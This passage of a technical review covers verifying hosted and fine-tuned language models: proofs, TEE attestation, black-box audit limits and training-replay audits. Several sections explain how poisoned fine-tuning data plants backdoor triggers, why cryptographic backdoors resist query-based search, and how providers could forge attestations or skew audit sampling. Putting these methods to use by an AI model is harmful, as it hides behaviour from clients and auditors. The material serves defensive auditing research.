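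To produce the proof, the provider runs the full-precision model over the recorded tokens. At each position, it compares the two versions' probability distributions for the next token by their *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If one version gives three tokens probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03 and the other gives 0.66, 0.30 and 0.04, the distance is 0.05. The auditor receives proof of how these distances are distributed and learns nothing about the weights.

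With Llama 3 70B at its normal 16-bit precision, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017 percent of positions. The share rose to 1.7 percent with 8-bit quantization and to 11 percent when the much smaller Llama 3 8B had written the answers. The auditor flags an answer if the distance exceeds a limit at too many positions. Few quantized answers contain enough evidence on their own, so the test caught between 1.3 and 10.3 percent of them, depending on the model and the questions. It caught 42 to 99 percent of answers from a smaller model.

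Low rates are sufficient if the auditor checks enough answers. Let α be the share of requests on which the provider cheats, d the chance that the test flags such an answer, and N the number of audits. The chance of at least one flag is

P = 1 − (1 − αd)ᴺ

If α is 10 percent and d is 1 percent, each audit has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the provider, and about 3,000 audits raise the overall chance, P, to 95 percent. The number of audits needed, N, does not depend on how many requests the provider serves, so auditing adds little to the workload of a large service.

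The formula assumes that the test never flags an honest answer. *IMMACULATE* estimates the false alarm rate at no more than one in 100,000. At that rate, an auditor who ran 3,000 audits a day and made an accusation after a single flag would wrongly accuse an honest provider on up to 3 percent of days. The proposed rule therefore requires four flags in one day. It catches the cheating provider on about 35 percent of days, but a provider that cheated all month would almost certainly be caught at least once. The false alarm rate is an extrapolation, since the experiments covered only a few thousand honest answers and the test flagged none of them.

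Recording the logits reduced the provider's throughput by 0.3 to 1 percent. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer. The abstract describes auditing "without trusted hardware", but the prototype recomputes the answer inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the server's CPU, instead of using a zero-knowledge proof. To avoid relying on that hardware, the provider would need a proof system like those described above, which would require more computation.

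### Token counts that leave no trace

Suppose a model reasons for 3,000 hidden tokens before it answers, and the provider bills the client for 5,000. The answer comes from the right model and has the right statistics, so comparing outputs can't reveal the overcharge. An auditor who can't see the hidden text also can't replay it or count its tokens.

Under IMMACULATE, the provider commits to the whole sequence of tokens, including the hidden ones, and the proof derives both the answer and the token count from that sequence. To report 5,000 tokens when the model generated 3,000, the provider would have to insert 2,000 that the model did not choose, and many of these should produce large distances. IMMACULATE supports this with a mathematical argument but does not test it in a separate experiment.

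In the padding attacks by Chen and colleagues, the model actually generates the extra tokens, so a proof of the token count would be valid. The client could object only if the evidence also committed the provider to the instructions it adds to the prompt. Song's design does this by including hidden prompts in the commitment.

### Trusted hardware and attestation

A TEE encrypts its memory and keeps out all other software on the machine, including the operating system that the provider controls. NVIDIA offers the feature in its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which work together with a TEE in the server's CPU, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The client gets its evidence from an *attestation*, a signed report on what the TEE is running. A typical check has four steps:

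1. The client sends a random number, so that the provider cannot reuse an old report.
2. The hardware hashes the firmware and software as they load. These hashes are called *measurements*. The serving program then hashes the weights.
3. The CPU and the GPU sign reports that contain the measurements, using keys that their manufacturers have certified. The CPU's report also includes the client's random number and the key for the encrypted connection, which shows that the connection ends inside the TEE.
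4. The client checks the signatures and the random number. It then compares the measurements with those of software it trusts, and the hash of the weights with the provider's commitment.

The comparison in the last step requires the most preparation. A matching hash identifies a program but does not show what the program does, and an attested program could still forward requests to a cheaper model on another machine. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source serving software and a reliable way to distribute the expected hashes.

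They also measured the overhead with Llama 3 8B on one H100:

| Measure | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

Cai and colleagues consider the 3 percent figure the most relevant, because providers handle many requests at once and charge by the token. But the largest models need many GPUs, and a test on one GPU doesn't measure the overhead of protecting the traffic between them. *IMMACULATE* cites an overhead of about 20 percent on the H100 from other work, which is still far less than the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs.

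Song points out that the method does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so providers that rely on those chips would have to change their hardware to adopt it. But developers have their own reasons to want TEEs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents them as a way to protect both its model weights and its users' data.

A TEE shifts the client's trust from the provider to the chip manufacturer. In 2025, several academic teams showed that the client also has to trust whoever can open the server. The teams placed inexpensive circuit boards between the processor and its memory modules to observe or manipulate the encrypted data. Some teams extracted the keys that the processor uses to sign its attestations. An attacker with such a key can sign an attestation for a TEE that does not exist.

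Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's declared protection for the H100 also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

These exclusions are a particular problem for audits, because the client suspects the provider, which may own the machines. In contrast, a bank that rents a TEE from a cloud company mainly worries about hackers and other customers, who have no access to the building. TEEs still stop a remote intruder or an employee who has only software access. They also make cheating riskier for a provider that rents its servers, since someone at the data centre would have to help. But a provider with its own data centre and a strong motive could forge the evidence.

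### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof or attestation applies to whatever weights the provider committed to, so the support firm's poisoned checkpoint would pass, as it would in a replay. The commitment does not show where the weights came from. To show that, the provider would need similar proofs or attestations for the training itself.

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, found that a provider can commit to a secret model that has a large declared size but needs only as much computation as a much smaller one, and still produce valid proofs.

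The commitment is still useful because it ties answers given at different times to one model. If an outside evaluator tests a model and the provider proves that the test answers came from the committed weights, later clients can check that they are using the same model. The support firm could use this check to confirm that nobody has replaced its chatbot since the first trial.

The table compares proofs and trusted hardware with replay.

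| Method | What the client has to trust | Cost | Who must hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof | Roughly 70 to 95 times ordinary inference with FlashProve | Provider only |
| Proofs for a random sample of requests (IMMACULATE) | The same, and that the provider cannot recognise audits; in the prototype, also a CPU's TEE | 0.3 to 1 percent of throughput, plus 400 to 900 times the inference time for each audited answer | Provider only |
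| TEE with attestation | The chip manufacturers, the attested software and everyone with physical access to the server | 3 to 16 percent for a small model on one GPU | Provider only, inside the TEE |
| Replay | The auditor, and that the recorded prompt, answer and seed are genuine | One forward pass over each sampled answer, usually cheaper than generating it; exact replay can slow the provider's server | Provider and auditor |

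## Why a private fine-tuned model is harder to audit through an API

The support firm wants to know whether the provider fine-tuned the chatbot as agreed, and whether the chatbot learned to send some customers to a fake payment page. The firm can send the chatbot as many questions as it is willing to pay for, but suppose the provider offers no proofs or attestations.

### No model to compare with

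Output tests such as Model Equality Testing compare a model's answers with those from a trusted copy, which the firm cannot get for its chatbot. The firm can count how often the chatbot begins an answer with "I'm sorry", but it doesn't know how often a faithfully trained chatbot would.

Cen and Alur, who treat audits as hypothesis tests, also argue in general terms that the auditor has to assume something about the inputs and about the systems that could have produced the answers. Without such assumptions, an audit has no defined false alarm rate.

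API-TAIL handles uncertainty about an endpoint's settings by running the claimed model under many honest configurations. For the chatbot, the auditor would have to run the models that honest training on the 10,000 dialogues could have produced. Training depends on random choices such as the order of the examples, so there are a great many of these models, and only the provider can produce any of them.

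If the firm ordered the same fine-tuning job again and compared the two chatbots, it could still miss a problem. If the provider cut the training short, it probably did so both times, and if the file contains poisoned dialogues, both chatbots learned from them. The firm could also fine-tune a public model on the same file, but because the base model is different, its answers would differ even if nothing was wrong with the provider's chatbot.

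Jin and colleagues assume in their verification scheme that the provider publishes a hash of the base model as a commitment. This does not solve the problem either, because the firm cannot use a hash to generate answers.

### A difference from the base model proves little

If the provider also sells access to the base model, the firm can compare the chatbot with it. If the two give indistinguishable answers, the provider probably skipped the training. A difference is much harder to interpret, because the fine-tuning the firm paid for should also change the answers. The rank test, for instance, flagged ordinary fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning.

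The size of the difference is not a reliable warning sign either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 clean examples, and separately on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the model to answer harmful questions when a trigger phrase followed them. This model complied with 96 percent of harmful questions that included the trigger and refused all of them without it. The table compares both fine-tuned models with the original on 100 questions from each of four standard tests.

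| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct answers | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct answers | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct answers | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, harmless questions refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

On the first three tests, the poisoned model stayed closer to the base model than the clean one did. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned training set was more varied, which may have preserved more of the model's abilities. They also attribute part of the drop in both models' scores to the answer format, because the tests require a letter as the answer and the training examples contained only free text. The comparison covers only one model of each kind, but an auditor who treated a large distance from the base model as a sign of tampering would have flagged the clean model instead of the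 poisoned one.

### The first recorded answer comes too late

Logprob tracking and border inputs compare an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones. The firm's endpoint did not exist until training was over, so any backdoor added during training is already reflected in the reference answers, and later checks will show no change.

### Searching without the model's internals

An auditor who holds the weights can compute *gradients*, which show how a small change in the input would affect the probability of a particular output. The auditor can use them to search, step by step, for additions to a customer's question that make a payment link more likely. The auditor can also subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones to isolate what fine-tuning changed. In a LoRA fine-tune, this difference is the product BA.

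The firm can do neither. Casper and colleagues list the methods that still work with queries alone: fixed test sets, handwritten attacks, automated trial and error, and *transfer attacks*. In a transfer attack, the auditor uses an open model's gradients to construct a harmful input, then tries it on the hosted model. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were transfer attacks. The method works when models share weaknesses, but a trigger planted in one model would not show up in an unrelated open one.

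### What 3,000 clean answers show

Suppose the firm sends 3,000 test questions and every answer is acceptable. If the chatbot failed on a share p of such questions, the chance of seeing no failures would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance is 5 percent when p is about 0.001, so the firm can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. This bound is useful for a support chatbot, but it holds only for the kinds of questions the firm sampled, which may never include the order code that activates the backdoor.

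Adding random triggers to the questions hardly helps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token triggers is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

The chance that 3,000 random guesses include the right sequence is about one in 42 billion. At 1,000 requests per second, trying every sequence would take about 4,000 years.

The auditor could put many guesses into one request. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping three-token sequences, so this would shorten the search to about four years if the trigger still works in the middle of random text. Even at a dollar per million tokens, the search would cost about $125 million.

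The trigger is much easier to find if it is something customers might naturally write. If the firm's order codes consist of two letters and four digits, there are 6.76 million possible codes, and 1,000 requests per second would cover them all in less than two hours. If the contractor who compiled the dialogues planted the code, it also appears in the firm's copy of the file. With about one code per dialogue, the firm could test every code in the file with about 10,000 requests. But if an insider at the provider added the poisoned examples, the firm's copy contains no clue to the trigger.

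A backdoor's trigger can be a pattern rather than a fixed string. Souly and colleagues cite work in which the trigger was a sentence structure, a writing style or a mention of events after the model's release. An auditor cannot list all such patterns, but realistic questions may contain them by chance. If one customer in 100 writes in the style that activates the backdoor, 3,000 realistic questions will include about 30 in that style. An attacker who expects tests will therefore prefer a rare pattern.

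A guided search for the trigger is faster than random guessing if similar phrases also affect the model's answers. In the poisoned Llama model, phrases that resembled the trigger produced a harmful answer about 7 percent of the time. An auditor who found one could vary it and keep the variants that produced harmful answers more often. But the first such phrase is hard to find, because a random guess is rarely close to the trigger and most similar phrases still produce a normal answer.

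### How few poisoned examples are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption separately for pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) and fine-tuning.

In the pretraining experiments, the researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary document, a trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those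 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-weight model's training tokens.

This matters to the support firm because it knows nothing about the data used to train the provider's base model. However, Souly and colleagues have not shown that a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the further training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. When they simulated such training on a poisoned model with 6.9 billion weights, the backdoor almost disappeared.

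The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the firm's situation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public API, with a backdoor that made the model answer English questions in German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, 50 to 90 poisoned ones were enough for the trigger to work more than 80 percent of the time.

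The contractor's sixty dialogues fall within that range, although a fake payment link may need more or fewer examples than a change of language. The number needed also depends on the learning rate. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 with 1,000 training examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80 percent fell from 90 to 20.

Souly and colleagues had only an ordinary customer's access to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They could confirm that the attack had worked because they knew the trigger, but an auditor with the same access would have to find the trigger first.

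Further training can weaken a backdoor of this kind. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on 100 extra examples of German questions answered in English reduced the attack's success rate to below 30 percent. But those examples directly targeted the hidden behaviour, and the support firm does not know which behaviour to target.

### A backdoor that queries cannot reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that some backdoors have triggers that no practical search can find, even with a method smarter than trying every possibility.

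"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays a company, Snoogle, to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back, and the accuracy is as high as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle could sell this service to applicants.

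The construction uses a *digital signature scheme*, which has two keys. The secret key produces signatures, and anyone can check them with the public key. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature for a new message is computationally infeasible, even for someone who has seen many signatures on other messages. Snoogle takes an honestly trained model h and adds a signature check:

h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

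Here w is the main part of the application, y is a single bit that encodes the decision Snoogle wants, and σ is the rest of the input. In an ordinary application, σ is not a valid signature, so h′ gives the same answer as h. To change the outcome, Snoogle sets y, signs the pair (w, y) and writes the signature into σ.

Any input on which h and h′ differ contains a valid signature, so an auditor who found one would have forged a signature. Finding such an input is therefore infeasible as long as forgery is. This holds for every efficient search strategy, known or unknown. The argument assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

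An auditor who caught someone carrying out the attack could not reproduce it on other applications, because a signature is valid for only one message, unlike a fixed trigger, which anyone who sees it once can reuse.

This first result hides the backdoor only from someone who queries the model. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that someone who inspects the model itself may notice the signature check, although even then they could not activate the backdoor.

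Their second result covers auditors who also have the weights and the training data. Snoogle follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the tampered model from an honestly trained one would require solving a problem that cryptographers or complexity theorists believe is intractable. But the proof applies only to two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the usual kind of training, which adjusts the weights repeatedly. The result does not show that backdoors in large language models are undetectable to someone who has the weights.

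Goldwasser and colleagues state both results for models that output a class or a single number, but the argument about queries extends to a hosted chatbot. The provider controls the software around the model, so it could use ordinary code to check every prompt for a signature and return any answer it liked when it found one. An auditor using the API would again have to forge a signature to detect this. Prompts also have room for a signature, which could look like a long tracking link.

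The contractor in the running example can supply dialogues, but it can't add a signature check to the provider's software. Its backdoor is a pattern that the model learned from examples, and the model may also react to inputs that only resemble the trigger, as the poisoned Llama model did. The proof therefore doesn't rule out finding a backdoor that was introduced through the data.

The proof also does not apply once the backdoor has been triggered. The firm can read its own chat logs and might notice an unfamiliar payment link, but at least one customer will already have received it.

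### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can find examples of failures by querying the model, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that there are no others.

Access to a model's internals can provide evidence that the model lacks a particular behavior. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. If a classifier cannot predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. Researchers do not yet know how to do this kind of analysis thoroughly for large models, so having the weights does not guarantee an answer.

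Casper and colleagues also object that queries do not let an auditor examine the parts of a system separately. If the support chatbot never shows a fake payment link, the firm can't tell whether the model would never write one or a filter removes it. If a filter removes it, the backdoor would become active again if the provider changed that filter.

Cen and Alur see an advantage in testing the whole system. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture and the trained model. Only access to the trained model provides direct evidence about the system people use. Queries also reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse them after the provider updates the model. They therefore regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, but say it is not always enough.

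A provider that recognises an auditor's requests can treat them differently, so the paper goes too far in claiming that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. Its own list of open problems includes ensuring that evidence from an audit matches the behaviour of the deployed system.

Their framework helps to show which claims queries can support. They write a requirement as g(f) ≤ 0, where f is the system under audit. The support firm might set two requirements:

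g₁(f) = share of ordinary questions that get a bad answer − 0.001

g₂(f) = greatest harm that any possible question can cause − η

Here η is the greatest harm the firm would accept. Suppose the auditor assumes the chatbot violates both requirements until evidence shows otherwise. The 3,000 clean answers are enough to reject that assumption for g₁ at the 5 percent level, if the provider answered the test questions the same way it answers other users' questions. They are not enough for g₂, because a chatbot with a rare trigger would very probably have given 3,000 clean answers too.

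The auditor could instead presume that the chatbot complies. The firm would then have to prove a violation, and a chatbot with a well-hidden backdoor would pass by default. Cen and Alur point out that this presumption gives the provider no incentive to disclose anything. If the auditor presumed a violation, the provider would have to open up its model or training records to meet g₂.

Cen and Alur make a strong case for using queries to check claims about typical behaviour, and a single bad answer from the endpoint proves a failure more directly than anything in the training records. But Casper and colleagues are right that queries are not enough to show that the chatbot has no backdoor. Jin and colleagues note that adversarial testing of a model's answers also cannot establish whether the provider followed the agreed training procedure, or whether the endpoint serves the resulting checkpoint.

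## Verifying the fine-tuning run

The support firm has nothing to compare its chatbot with, but it knows that the provider should have trained a specific base model on the firm's 10,000 dialogues with the agreed settings. Training is a computation, so an auditor can replay parts of it if the provider has kept the right records. This would test the first two claims on the firm's list, that the provider started from the promised base model and trained it as agreed.

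### One training step

Suppose the provider trains on the dialogues in batches of 50, so that one pass over the file takes 200 steps. In each step, it runs the model on the batch and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the agents' replies. It then works backwards through the layers to find each trainable weight's gradient, which measures how strongly that weight affects the loss. A procedure called the *optimizer* uses the gradients to change the weights.

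The optimizer carries information over from earlier steps. The widely used AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square. A simplified version with only the first average, m, works like this:

m(new) = 0.9 m(old) + 0.1 g

w(new) = w(old) − η m(new)

Here g is the gradient, w the weight and η the learning rate. If g is 2 and the old average is 0, the new average is 0.2. If the old average is 1, the new one is 1.1, and the same batch moves the weight more than five times as far. An auditor who has only the weights and the batch therefore can't repeat the step.

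Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, list what a complete record of the training state S has to contain for a LoRA fine-tune: the LoRA weights, the optimizer's averages and step counters, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data. With all of this, and the frozen base weights, a step is a function of the previous state and the batch x:

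S(i) = T(S(i − 1), x(i))

### Commit, seal, sample, replay

An audit based on this function has five stages:

1. **Agree.** The provider publishes a hash of the base model. The client hashes its training file, and both sides fix the settings.
2. **Commit.** During training, the provider hashes a record of each step, which covers the state before and after, the batch and the loss. Each record includes the hash of the one before, which fixes their order. Every few steps, the provider also saves a full checkpoint.
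3. **Seal.** After the last step, the provider publishes a hash that covers all the records, along with a hash of the finished weights.
4. **Sample.** The auditor picks steps at random.
5. **Replay.** For each of these steps, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, reruns the training up to that point and compares the results with the records.

The provider has to commit to hashes of its records before the auditor draws the sample. If it knew that the auditor would check steps 12, 57 and 140, it could compute those steps honestly and invent the rest. A hash does not show that a record is true, so the provider can still commit to invented numbers, but it can't correct them after learning which steps the auditor will replay.

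Xia and colleagues propose deriving the sample from the seal and a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times, so that neither side can choose the sample. Their prototype uses locally generated random numbers instead. Jin and colleagues warn that if an audit begins during training, the provider can watch how often the auditor checks and which parts it favours, then tamper where checks are rare. They recommend waiting until training is over.

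### The chance of finding a bad step

If k of N steps are bad and the auditor checks s steps at random, the chance that at least one bad step is in the sample is

P = 1 − (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × …

with s fractions in the product. For 200 steps, ten checks and one bad step, the product is 199/200 × 198/199 × … × 190/191. Almost everything cancels, which leaves 190/200, so P is 5 percent.

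| Bad steps out of 200 | Chance that ten checks include one | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 19 |
| 5 | 22.83% | 3.38 |
| 10 | 40.85% | 1.45 |
| 100 | 99.92% | less than 0.01 |

The last column is (1 − P)/P. Cheating loses money on average if the penalty is larger than this number times what the provider gains from undetected cheating, assuming somebody can enforce the penalty.

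The bottom row describes a provider that skips half the training to save money, and ten checks are more than enough to catch it. An attacker can plant a backdoor in far fewer steps. Jin and colleagues tested two published methods that write a backdoor directly into the weights, changing four layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Replaying the affected part of the training clearly exposed both edits. But an insider could make such an edit between two steps and train honestly before and after it. Ten checks would then miss it 95 percent of the time, and the auditor would need to check 180 of the 200 steps for a 90 percent chance of finding it. A contractual penalty also does little to deter an insider if the employer has to pay it.

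If an insider swaps in sixty poisoned dialogues and scatters them at random over the 200 batches, they would affect about 52 steps, and ten checks would find at least one of those steps with a probability of about 95 percent. Packing the dialogues into two batches would affect only two steps and reduce the probability to 9.8 percent. A careful attacker will therefore pack them if the backdoor takes hold when the examples arrive together.

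Replay is somewhat more likely to detect a bad step than these figures suggest, because the auditor also reruns the steps between the checkpoint and the sampled step. For one arrangement of five skipped updates, with a checkpoint every five steps, Xia and colleagues calculate that this raises the chance of detection from 22.83 to 55 percent. An attacker can limit the effect by placing the bad step just before a checkpoint, where the fewest replays will reach it.

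### Proof-of-Learning

Jia and colleagues introduced the first scheme of this kind for AI models, Proof-of-Learning, in 2021. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes its purpose as showing that a developer had performed the computation needed to train a model. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier reruns some of the intervals and accepts them if the resulting weights are within a distance δ of the saved ones. The tolerance allows for small rounding differences between GPU runs. To save work, the verifier reruns only the intervals with the largest weight changes in each pass over the data, since a forged record is likely to contain sudden jumps.

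Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included all seven inventors of the scheme, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a forger can exploit both the tolerance and the selection rule. The forger can hide invented steps within the tolerance. Because the selection rule is known in advance, the forger can also steer the verifier towards steps that will pass.

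An earlier attack by other researchers depended on very loose settings, such as letting the weights differ by 10 percent after 100 steps, so a verifier could stop it by choosing stricter ones. The new attacks worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a provably robust version without a better theory of how noise affects training.

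AFTUNE (2026) keeps the tolerance but tries to show that it is too small to help an attacker, while ReplayAudit (2026) requires exact agreement.

### AFTUNE: replay without revealing the weights

Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE (March 2026) for providers that keep their weights secret. The replay runs inside a TEE on the provider's side, and the client learns only whether the check succeeded.

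Running the whole training job inside the TEE is impractical. On the test machine, the TEE had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for a large language model. Even a small vision model took 211 seconds to train inside the TEE, compared with 7 seconds outside. AFTUNE therefore runs the training on ordinary GPUs and afterwards uses the TEE to check small pieces of the training.

Each piece, or *block*, covers a few layers over a few steps. Take layers 5 to 8 in steps 41 to 48. For this block, the provider hashes and stores:

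- the activations that enter layer 5 and leave layer 8 in each of the eight steps
- the gradients at the same two edges, which travel in the opposite direction
- the weights and optimizer state of the four layers before step 41 and after step 48

These values determine everything that happens inside the block. The client receives the hashes during training, and the provider stores the data. If the client selects this block, the TEE loads the stored data and checks it against the hashes. It then recomputes the forward passes, backward passes and weight updates, and checks that the results match the stored ones to within a small rounding error.

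The client can trust a block's starting values only because they are also the end values of neighbouring blocks. For example, the activations that enter layer 5 come from the block with layers 1 to 4, and the weights before step 41 come from the block that ends with step 40. This chain leads back to the hash of the base model and the client's own data, so a client that checked every block would verify the entire run.

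The table shows the cost of full fine-tuning on 2,048 examples with SGD, a simpler optimizer than AdamW.

| Model | Block size | Extra training time | Stored data | TEE time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
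| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 layers, 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

AdamW has more state to save, so with the middle block size it raised the extra time for the Llama model from 21 to 33 percent and the storage from 146 to 207 gigabytes. LoRA reduced the figures to about 16 percent and 115 gigabytes, mainly because the provider has far fewer changing weights to hash. At that rate, one pass over the support firm's 10,000 dialogues would produce more than half a terabyte.

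With the middle block size, the Llama run has roughly 128 blocks. Checking all of them would take about 1.7 hours of TEE time for a training job that took 76 seconds. Several TEEs can share the work, but most clients will still check only a sample.

The client can also focus its checks on the blocks that a particular attack must affect. Jin and colleagues calculate that if a provider replaces 10 percent of the training examples, a client that checks 20 percent of all blocks at random catches it 35.9 percent of the time. With half as many checks, all on blocks that contain the first layers, where the data enters, the rate rises to 97.8 percent. This works best when the provider does not expect it, because a provider could otherwise compute the first layers on the correct batch and switch to the poisoned one in later layers. Jin and colleagues assume that the client keeps its strategy secret.

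### What fits inside the tolerance

Jin and colleagues also tried to exploit AFTUNE's tolerance. For the training checks, they looked for the smallest change to the weights that would plant a backdoor or make the model get a chosen example wrong. These changes were orders of magnitude larger than normal rounding error, even in *bfloat16*, a common 16-bit number format. The client would therefore detect a single edit of this kind if it happened to check the block containing it.

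AFTUNE can also check individual answers, which links the verified checkpoint to what the endpoint serves. The provider records the activations between groups of layers, and the TEE recomputes one group. For the two language models, this increased response time by 4 to 15 percent and used about 1 to 4 megabytes per request.

The tolerance is a problem in bfloat16, because the changes to the activations that were enough to alter the model's output were often no larger than the rounding error. Any threshold that accepted honest answers would also accept some manipulated ones. Jin and colleagues point out that a provider would have to compute such a change while the client waits, but they do not count this as a security guarantee. They recommend at least 32-bit precision, which shrank the rounding error by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. This is a considerable demand, because providers commonly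 serve 16-bit weights.

### ReplayAudit: exact replay and guided sampling

ReplayAudit, which Xia and colleagues published in November 2026, requires the auditor to reproduce every recorded state bit for bit, so there is no error tolerance for a provider to exploit. To make this possible, the provider trains with kernels that always add numbers in the same order. The auditor's results matched exactly for all 2,100 steps tested with models of 7 to 14 billion weights, but the auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. For a 7-billion-weight model, training took 13 to 50 percent longer, depending on the length of the texts. Nearly all of the extra time came from the slower kernels, and hashing and recording added less than 1 percent.

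The auditor receives the checkpoints and batches and also needs the base model to rerun any of the training, so the provider must reveal the weights. A provider of a proprietary model might accept this for an outside auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, but is unlikely to accept it for every customer.

ReplayAudit's new contribution is its method for choosing which steps to check. For every step, the provider reports the loss and the *update norm*, which measures how far the weights moved. The auditor scores each step by how unusual its change in loss and its update norm are compared with the rest of the run. About 80 percent of the checks go to the 15 percent of steps with the highest scores, and the auditor draws the rest at random from the remaining steps. The scores affect only which steps are checked. The auditor decides whether a step passes by replaying it, which also reveals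 false reports.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 100 steps and quadrupled the learning rate in five of them. Two of the five were among the 15 highest-scoring steps. With 12 checks, ten go to those 15 steps and miss both bad ones with a probability of

(5 × 4)/(15 × 14) = 0.095

The other two checks come from the remaining 90 steps and miss all five bad ones with a probability of 0.891. The chance of missing every bad step is 0.095 × 0.891, or 8.5 percent, so the auditor finds at least one 91.5 percent of the time. Purely random sampling needs 37 checks to have more than a 90 percent chance of finding one.

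The table shows how many checks are needed for a 90 percent chance and the median time a full audit takes with that many checks.

| Manipulation | Bad steps among the 15 highest scores | Checks, random | Checks, guided | Audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 in 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 265 s → 135 s (−49%) |
| Learning rate × 4 in 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 189 s → 63 s (−67%) |
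| 5 skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 265 s → 365 s (+38%) |

None of the skipped updates received a high score, so most of the guided checks were on steps where no update had been skipped. Guided sampling made this audit 38 percent slower. The comparison also relies on information an auditor would not have in practice, because Xia and colleagues used the positions of the bad steps to calculate how many checks were necessary.

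A provider could deliberately distort the scores by reporting unremarkable values for the steps it tampered with. The auditor would detect the false values if it replayed one of those steps, but they make the auditor less likely to choose one. In a test of this tactic with 200 steps, five of them tampered with, the guided method needed 92 checks and random sampling needed 74. Proof-of-Learning had a similar weakness. ReplayAudit limits the damage by drawing some steps at random.

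Sampling may also not save any time in a run this short. Xia and colleagues timed audits that targeted every step, which took 766 seconds because the software handled each target separately and replayed 395 steps in total, at about 1.9 seconds per step. Replaying all 100 steps once, in order, should therefore take little more than three minutes. This is less time than the random audit with 37 checks took, and it would find every bad step.

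### Retraining and settling disputes

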